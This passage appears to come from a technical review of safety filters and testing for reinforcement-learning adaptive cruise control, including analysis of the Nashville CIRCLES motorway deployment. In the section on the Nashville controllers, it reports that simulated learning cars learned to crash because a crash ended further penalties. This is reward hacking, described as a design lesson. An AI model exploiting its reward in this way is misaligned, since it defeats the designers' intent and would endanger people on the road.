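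The adaptive filter times its braking to the deceleration the car can currently achieve, so it does not command dry-road braking when the road is slippery. It cannot increase the available braking, though. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 24 m/s, it needs 14 m of spare gap to match the lead vehicle's speed at 3.6 m/s² and 26 m at 2.0 m/s². If a loss of grip reduces the available deceleration from 3.6 to 2.0 m/s² when 20 m remain, the car will break the limit under any filter. The program may still have a solution for a while, because the variable that relaxes its condition has no upper bound. Finding a solution therefore does not prove that the car can stop in time.

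Li and colleagues' governor can also have no solution at high closing speeds, because they stopped the recursion after ten rounds. The designer can avoid this by running the recursion until another round adds no states.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem by checking the distance between vehicles until they stop. Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle carried out one more action and then braked fully along its route. It permits an action only if the vehicles would keep their distance throughout, and it limits how much of the remaining margin the action may use up. If the previous step met this condition, full braking also meets it, so under the filter's assumptions there is always a permitted action. For a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s², the filter must predict 22 half-second steps, more than twice the length of Li and colleagues' recursion. The proof applies to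 connected vehicles that all cooperate, so it may not hold when a human is driving the car ahead.

### Dangers outside the stated limit

Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the gap in front of the car. It covers cut-ins only if the designer also assumes something about other drivers, such as Xu and colleagues' condition that a collision is still avoidable when a new vehicle cuts in.

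Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², and a driver 30 m behind at the same speed brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1.5 s. By then, the gap has shrunk to 21 m and the following car is 12 m/s faster. It hits the ego vehicle 1.75 s later, still 12 m/s faster. The filter has stayed within its limit, but if it braked because of a false radar reading, it has caused the crash.

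Yu and colleagues include the drivers behind the automated car in the filter. The gap in front of the car is a hard constraint, while the gaps behind it are soft constraints that the program may relax at a penalty. They give the front gap priority partly because a crash there would endanger the drivers behind too. They also note that people may not drive as the filter's model predicts. The protection for the drivers behind is therefore weaker than a guarantee, but it favors earlier and gentler braking when that is possible.

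A front-gap limit also leaves out how changes in speed spread along a line of cars. Engineers call a line string stable if speed fluctuations shrink from one car to the next. If each car amplifies a fluctuation by 10%, a dip of 1 m/s grows to 6.7 m/s after 20 cars. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*, a common constant-headway controller is string stable at any headway if it responds immediately. With a delay, its headway must be more than twice the delay. Li and colleagues' target of 1.5 s would therefore be long enough for such a controller with a 0.5 s delay, but not with a 1 s delay.

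*Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* explains why braking limits can create waves even if a controller is string stable for small disturbances. Suppose the ego vehicle follows the lead vehicle at 30 m/s with a 1.5 s headway, or 45 m, and the lead vehicle slows to 10 m/s at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle starts braking at the same moment but at 3 m/s², it is only 3 m behind when it reaches 10 m/s, but a 1.5 s headway at that speed is 15 m. It has to drive more slowly than 10 m/s to rebuild the gap, so the car behind it has to slow down even more. The study found that a Tesla, a Honda and a Toyota had lower braking limits at higher speeds. In its simulations, limited braking was more dangerous in lines that included string-unstable cars.

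These waves can make the assumption about the lead vehicle false. If one car with Li and colleagues' governor follows another, the front car may brake at 3 m/s², although the rear car's governor is designed for a lead vehicle that never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². When the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, the gap needed to avoid contact is 33 m if the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and 83 m if it brakes at 3 m/s².

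## How the methods are tested, in simulation and on the road

Most cruise-control experiments, including Li and colleagues' test, take place entirely in simulation. The lead vehicle replays a standard driving cycle, which sets its speed at every second, and the ego vehicle follows it using the controller under test. The researchers report how often the car broke its safety limit, how much reward it earned, how much fuel it used and how long each decision took to compute.

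### What each measure can hide

A violation rate depends on how researchers count violations and when they end an episode. Suppose a car drives 100 episodes of 30 s and breaks its headway limit for 10 s in one of them. The violation rate is 1% of episodes but only 0.3% of half-second steps. If the simulator ends an episode at the first violation, the rate falls to about 0.02% of steps. With a limit of 1 s, the rate also counts a headway of 0.99 s the same as a crash, so researchers also need to report the smallest gap or the impact speed.

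Studies that combine violations during and after training into one total can hide which learner is safer, because the answer can depend on whether training happens on a real car or in a simulator. Suppose learner A breaks the limit in 500 of its first 1,000 training episodes and never again, while learner B breaks it in 1% of episodes throughout training and afterwards. After 10,000 training episodes, A has 500 violations and B has 100, so B is less dangerous to train on a real car. If both train in a simulator, A is better, because only behaviour after training reaches the road, and by then A has stopped breaking the limit.

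Learners trained with a safety filter also need to be tested with the filter off. A filter can bring violations to zero during and after training, but Wang's filtered driving agent crashed in 29% of trips once the filter was removed.

Total reward can hide a loss of safety. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, predictive control kept the gap to the car ahead better than the learned policy did, but scored worse because its commands were jerky.

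A gain in fuel economy may come partly from slower driving. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations for a motorway test near Nashville in which a learned controller raised fuel economy on an open road from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon but cut the average speed by 28%. The researchers used this controller only below 60 mph and trained another for higher speeds. The second controller saved no fuel on the open road but kept up with traffic.

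The longest computing time matters more than the average. Li and colleagues' governor took about 30 ms on average. A program that took 20 ms in 99% of steps and 1.02 s in the rest would have the same average, but it would miss the half-second deadline 72 times an hour.

### The main experiments compared

The table compares seven experiments on car-following. The Nashville test is in the last row.

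| Study | Lead vehicle | Safety limit | Compared with | Noise | Amount of testing | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | parts of a city cycle | headway of 1 to 2 s | Q-learning without a filter | none in the model | 20 training runs | simulation |
| Hailemichael and colleagues | standard cycles | minimum distance | PID, learner with penalties | no measurement noise | highway and urban cycles | simulation |
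| SFRL-ACC | random braking and cut-ins | time to collision | predictive control | random traffic | 180 test trials | simulation |
| Cheng and colleagues | simulated drivers | gap of 2 m | same learners without a filter | random accelerations | repeated trials, two algorithms | simulation |
| Fulton and Platzer | constant speed | no contact | Q-learning without monitors | random jumps in some tests | about 12,800 starting states | simulation |
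| Alan and colleagues | recorded hard braking | gap based on both speeds | ordinary barrier filter | real truck | 27 runs | test drives |
| Jang and colleagues | motorway traffic | the car's own gap control | traffic further behind the test cars | real cars and traffic | three mornings | public motorway |

Each of these studies uses a different safety limit, so we can't rank the methods by their violation rates. The baselines also differ in strength. Predictive control is a strong baseline, but Q-learning without a filter is easy to beat on safety.

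Neither experiment with real vehicles involved learning on the road. Alan and colleagues' truck followed a hand-designed rule, and the Nashville cars used policies trained beforehand. The evidence that a filter keeps a car safe while it learns therefore comes from the simulations.

### What zero violations prove

Suppose each episode has the same unknown probability p of containing a violation, and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5%:

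p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is approximately 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05 (about −3.0). The bound is 4.9% after 60 clean episodes and 1.7% after 180. SFRL-ACC had 60 clean trials in each of three situations, so the bound for cut-ins alone is 4.9%. The 1.7% bound applies only to an equal mix of the three situations.

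The bound falls slowly. A 30 s episode at 20 m/s covers 600 m. To show with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once per million kilometres, a researcher needs 3 million kilometres without a violation, or 5 million episodes. A single violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the researcher then repairs the controller, the count must restart, because the earlier episodes tested a different controller.

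Counting steps instead of episodes makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twenty clean drives of 30 s contain 1,200 half-second steps, which would give a bound of 3/1,200, or 0.25%. But consecutive steps are not independent, since a car at a safe distance now will almost certainly still be at one after half a second. Counting the 20 drives instead gives a bound of 14%. Li and colleagues' 20 training runs give the same bound on the chance that another run would contain a violation.

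Choosing the best of several policies also weakens the evidence. Suppose a designer trains eight policies that each crash in 1% of episodes, tests each in 100 episodes and reports one with no crashes. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the eight completes its tests without a crash. The designer therefore has to test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

When a filter has a safety proof, running it in simulation without failures mainly tests the software and doesn't show how often the proof's assumptions fail on the road. The bound of 3/n applies only to driving conditions like those in the test.

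### Replayed and worst-case lead vehicles

A replayed driving cycle never includes braking harder than the hardest in the recording. Li and colleagues' lead vehicle never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s², so their tests would not have included an emergency stop, however many drives were run.

A poor controller can pass such a test. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 30 m behind the lead vehicle, both at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle takes 1 s to react and never brakes harder than 2 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes to a halt at 1.5 m/s², the ego vehicle stops well behind it, but if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at 16 m/s.

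In a worst-case test, the lead vehicle does whatever is most dangerous within stated bounds. In the two-car model with a known filter, it usually brakes as hard as the bounds allow, from every starting state on a grid. The researcher has to leave out states in which no controller could prevent a crash, as Fulton and Platzer did. The test produces a map of the states in which the controller fails, which is easier to compare between studies than a violation rate.

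When a neural network controls the following car, the lead vehicle's most dangerous behaviour may not be obvious. It could be gentle braking followed by a short acceleration, for example. If the lead vehicle can choose between just two accelerations every half-second, a 30 s drive has about 10¹⁸ possible versions. Nobody can simulate them all, so researchers have to either search for bad cases or prove that none exists, and a search that finds no crash is weaker evidence than a proof.

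Replaying recorded traffic is still useful because it shows how the car behaves in ordinary driving, where passengers spend nearly all their time. A worst-case test doesn't measure fuel use or comfort. Failing one also doesn't show how often the car would crash, because the test doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs.

A replayed lead vehicle also cannot react. Cut-ins are harder to replay, because other drivers decide whether to enter a gap partly by its size. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a model in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap and the lead vehicle's speed. They fitted it to motorway data and used it only in evaluation. The model places each new car only where the situation is safe after the cut-in, so the test measures whether the controller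 still saves fuel when other cars fill its gaps, but not whether it can handle a dangerous cut-in.

### Exploring only in simulation

If the car explores only in a simulator, the designer can install a fixed policy before the first drive. A fixed policy is also easier to test, because every test episode uses the same controller.

A policy trained in simulation can learn only what the simulator contains. One reason for using learning in trucks was to adapt to changing loads, but a policy that is fixed after training can do this only if the training included those loads and the policy can detect them. The simulator can also be wrong, which makes the policy behave differently on the road than in simulation. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap.

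Adding noise during training can make a policy less sensitive to this gap. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with scaled-down cars at a roundabout. A policy trained with noise in its observations and actions reduced travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise.

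Zhang and colleagues' own system controls speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It has run day and night since March 2024, with 67 controllers on a 17-mile stretch, and made about 10 million decisions in its first weeks. They brought the policy onto the road in four steps:

1. They trained eight simulated signs on a seven-mile stretch, then tested the policy on a longer stretch with different traffic.
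2. They added a mask that removes forbidden actions and several rules that correct the remaining output.
3. They fed live sensor data to the policy without letting it change the real signs.
4. They connected it to the signs.

The third step tests the policy on real inputs without risk, but it cannot show how traffic would respond to the policy's decisions. In cruise control, a human driver controls the gap during this step, so the policy is not tested on the gaps that its own commands would create.

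Up to 98% of the time, the safety rules didn't correct the speed limit the policy chose. That doesn't mean 98% of its decisions were safe, because the rules enforce requirements such as the maximum limit on each stretch. Before they apply, the mask removes actions that would lower the limit by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. Drivers also have time to use their own judgement when a speed limit is wrong, whereas a wrong acceleration moves the car immediately.

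### The Nashville controllers

The largest road test of learned cruise control so far used the same motorway. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars, each with a trained driver at the wheel, into the morning traffic to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the speed fluctuations that grow from car to car in a string-unstable line. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two layers. A central server estimated traffic speeds along the road and sent each car a target speed, and a controller in each car determined how to follow it.

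Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controllers on recordings from an instrumented car on the same road. They used 50 s pieces of four recordings for training and six other recordings for evaluation. In the simulator, a lead vehicle replayed a recording, followed by one learning car and 24 simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that made traffic waves grow at low speed. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

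Jang and colleagues first rewarded low fuel use and gentle acceleration by the learning car alone, and simulated cars learned to crash because a crash prevented further penalties. Adding 1 to the reward at every step and penalising gaps outside a permitted range did not stop the crashes. The crashes stopped when the reward counted the fuel used by all 25 cars and the program looked further ahead. These two changes were made together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. The crashes all happened in simulation, which is a strong practical reason to test there before using real cars.

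The team developed two types of controller. An acceleration-based controller observes the gap, the lead vehicle's speed and its own speed, and commands an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². A settings-based controller changes only the maximum speed and time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 s) of the car's adaptive cruise control, and the manufacturer's system still controls when the car brakes. The team chose the settings-based controller for the road because it worked on far more cars. It observed only whether a vehicle was within about 80 m, not the exact gap.

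### The six-second override

In simulation, a fixed rule overrides the acceleration-based policy whenever a modified time to collision falls to 6 s or less. The car then brakes at 3 m/s². The modified closing speed is

v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v₁

where v is the ego speed and v₁ the lead speed, both in metres per second. The rule exaggerates the ego speed because the ordinary time to collision is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, even if they are only 1 m apart. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the modified closing speed is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 m/s, so the override acts at a gap of

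6 × 5 = 30 m

This is a headway of 1 s. In general, the override gap is 6c + 0.8v + 6 metres, where c is the real closing speed and v is the ego speed, both in m/s. At an ego speed of 30 m/s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the override gap is 90 m, although braking at 3 m/s² removes that closing speed before the gap shrinks by 17 m if the lead vehicle holds its speed.

Lichtlé and colleagues state that they chose the numbers heuristically, so the rule has no proof like those for Li and colleagues' governor or a force-limited barrier function. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s with a 30 m gap, and the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 3 m/s², it avoids a collision only if the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 3.75 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it about 3.5 s later at a closing speed of 17 m/s.

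The override also brakes fully when a small correction would be enough. For example, if the gap is 29 m and both cars hold 30 m/s, it commands 3 m/s² of braking. The reward penalises gaps in which the override would act, so the policy learns to avoid them. Correction penalties for safety filters have a similar effect.

The cars on the road relied instead on the manufacturer's cruise control and its safety functions. The team also kept the requested maximum speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. Even if the policy chose the shortest time gap and the highest permitted speed, the car would only behave like an ordinary car with its cruise control set to a 1.2 s gap. These safeguards limited the danger from a bad policy much more than its training did.

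### What happened on the road

The team converted the trained network to a format that the car's computer could run, compared the two versions' outputs on the same inputs, and then carried out test drives. The drives revealed faults that had little to do with learning. For example, the software detected westbound travel from changes in the car's satellite-measured position, and small errors in that position made this detection unreliable when traffic stood still.

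More faults appeared during the test week. On Monday, more than 80 Nissan Rogues drove with ordinary adaptive cruise control while five tried the learned controller. The cars responded late to commands, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car stopped completely. Bad weather kept most cars off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned controller on Wednesday and Thursday. The server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or failed to respond. The full fleet drove on Friday without any listed problem.

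These faults are a reason to test the whole vehicle and not just the policy. They also make the results harder to interpret, because the cars did not run exactly the same system on all three days.

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded every vehicle. Jang and colleagues could not observe the same traffic without the test cars, and traffic varied too much between days for a fair comparison, so they compared vehicles close behind a test car with vehicles further back. Those close behind had less variable speeds and a lower estimated rate of fuel use.

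In slower traffic on Friday, speeds and accelerations were less spread out close behind the test cars. The determinant of their variance matrix, a measure of this spread, was 10.2 within 300 m behind a test car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m behind. The area covered by the data grows with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller in the closer range.

This is reasonable evidence of smoother traffic, but it doesn't show that the test cars caused it. The drivers used assigned lanes, and the test cars were not spread evenly over the road, so vehicles near them may have been in different traffic anyway. The fuel result is also weakened because the study measured fuel per unit of time, and vehicles close behind the test cars were slower on average. A slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1.0 g a second at 20 m/s uses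 50 g per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 g a second at 25 m/s uses 48 g.

*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the road test, reports an energy saving of 15–20% around the controlled cars. In a simulation based on one recording of congested traffic, the same learned controller raised fuel economy by 9.1% when one car in 25 used it. The simulated figure comes from directly comparing traffic with and without the controlled cars, which was not possible in the road test.

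Hand-designed controllers also improved traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such controller, tested on a single car during the same week, reduced speed oscillations in dense traffic. In Jang and colleagues' simulations of a stop-and-go wave, the best hand-designed controller reached 44.6 miles per gallon and the learned controller 46.0, compared with 37.9 for simulated human drivers. At a bottleneck, the hand-designed controller did slightly better than the learned one, with 35.0 miles per gallon compared with 34.6.

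The test is too small to be strong evidence of safety. The cameras captured about 13 million data points from the test cars at roughly 24 a second, or about 150 hours of driving, some of it under ordinary cruise control. Even 150 hours without a crash would not rule out a crash rate of one every 50 hours at the 95% confidence level. The test gives much better evidence that a learned policy can work through a production cruise controller than that the policy is safe.

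### Exploring on a test bench

In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) let a program explore on a real vehicle in a climate chamber. The vehicle stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the vehicle stays in place. The researchers, from the truck maker DAF, Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted to find the most efficient setting for the heat pump that cools the cabin. The program did not control the vehicle's speed.

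The program chose how far the refrigerant should cool below its condensing temperature. If the pressure after the compressor rises too high, it can damage the system, so the researchers set limits of 21 bar in one test and 19 bar in another. The exploration works as follows:

1. The program starts from a setting known to be safe and tries one slightly lower and one slightly higher, to learn which direction raises the pressure.
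2. A Gaussian process estimates the reward for every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate.
3. The program picks the most uncertain setting among those that could still turn out to be the best.
4. If that setting lies closer to the pressure limit than any tried before, the program takes only a small step towards it. A reciprocal barrier function makes the steps smaller as the pressure approaches the limit.

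The method first ran in simulation, where it needed 18 trials (1.5 hours) and stayed within the limit. Random exploration needed 25 trials and exploration guided only by uncertainty needed 22, and both exceeded the limit. On the test bench, the program stayed within both pressure limits and came within 2% of the best achievable reward.

The method doesn't need a model of the heat pump, but the designer has to supply a safe starting setting and know that the pressure rises or falls steadily with the setting. The bench tests were also a fairly easy test of safety. The best setting was 14.4 °C, and the pressure would have reached its limit only above 21 °C, so the program could find the best setting without going near the limit.

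This exploration was manageable partly because each simulated trial took only about five minutes, most of it spent waiting for the system to settle. Nothing else in the chamber interfered with the program, either. Car-following has neither advantage, since a following car has no settled state to wait for and the lead driver can brake mid-trial. Garg and colleagues describe their work as a step towards learning in a vehicle on the road, and plan to test more operating conditions.

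### Controllers that keep learning in use

If a controller keeps learning after approval, its test results no longer describe the car on the road. A car that meets the cut-in rule of UN Regulation 157 one month may break it the next if its policy has changed.

The manufacturer could repeat the tests after every update. Showing a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a violation. At 30 s each, that is 250 hours of driving, which a fast simulator can complete overnight. Cars would therefore record data on the road, and the manufacturer would retrain the policy centrally, test it and send out a fixed policy, so that the cars would not explore on their own.

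Alternatively, the policy can keep changing inside a filter that stays the same. The proofs for Li and colleagues' governor and for the shields hold for any policy, so an update doesn't invalidate them. The approval would then rest on the filter, its assumptions and the fallback system, so the manufacturer must not let the learner change any of these. But an update could worsen comfort, fuel use or the car's effect on the drivers behind it, so the policy would still need some testing.
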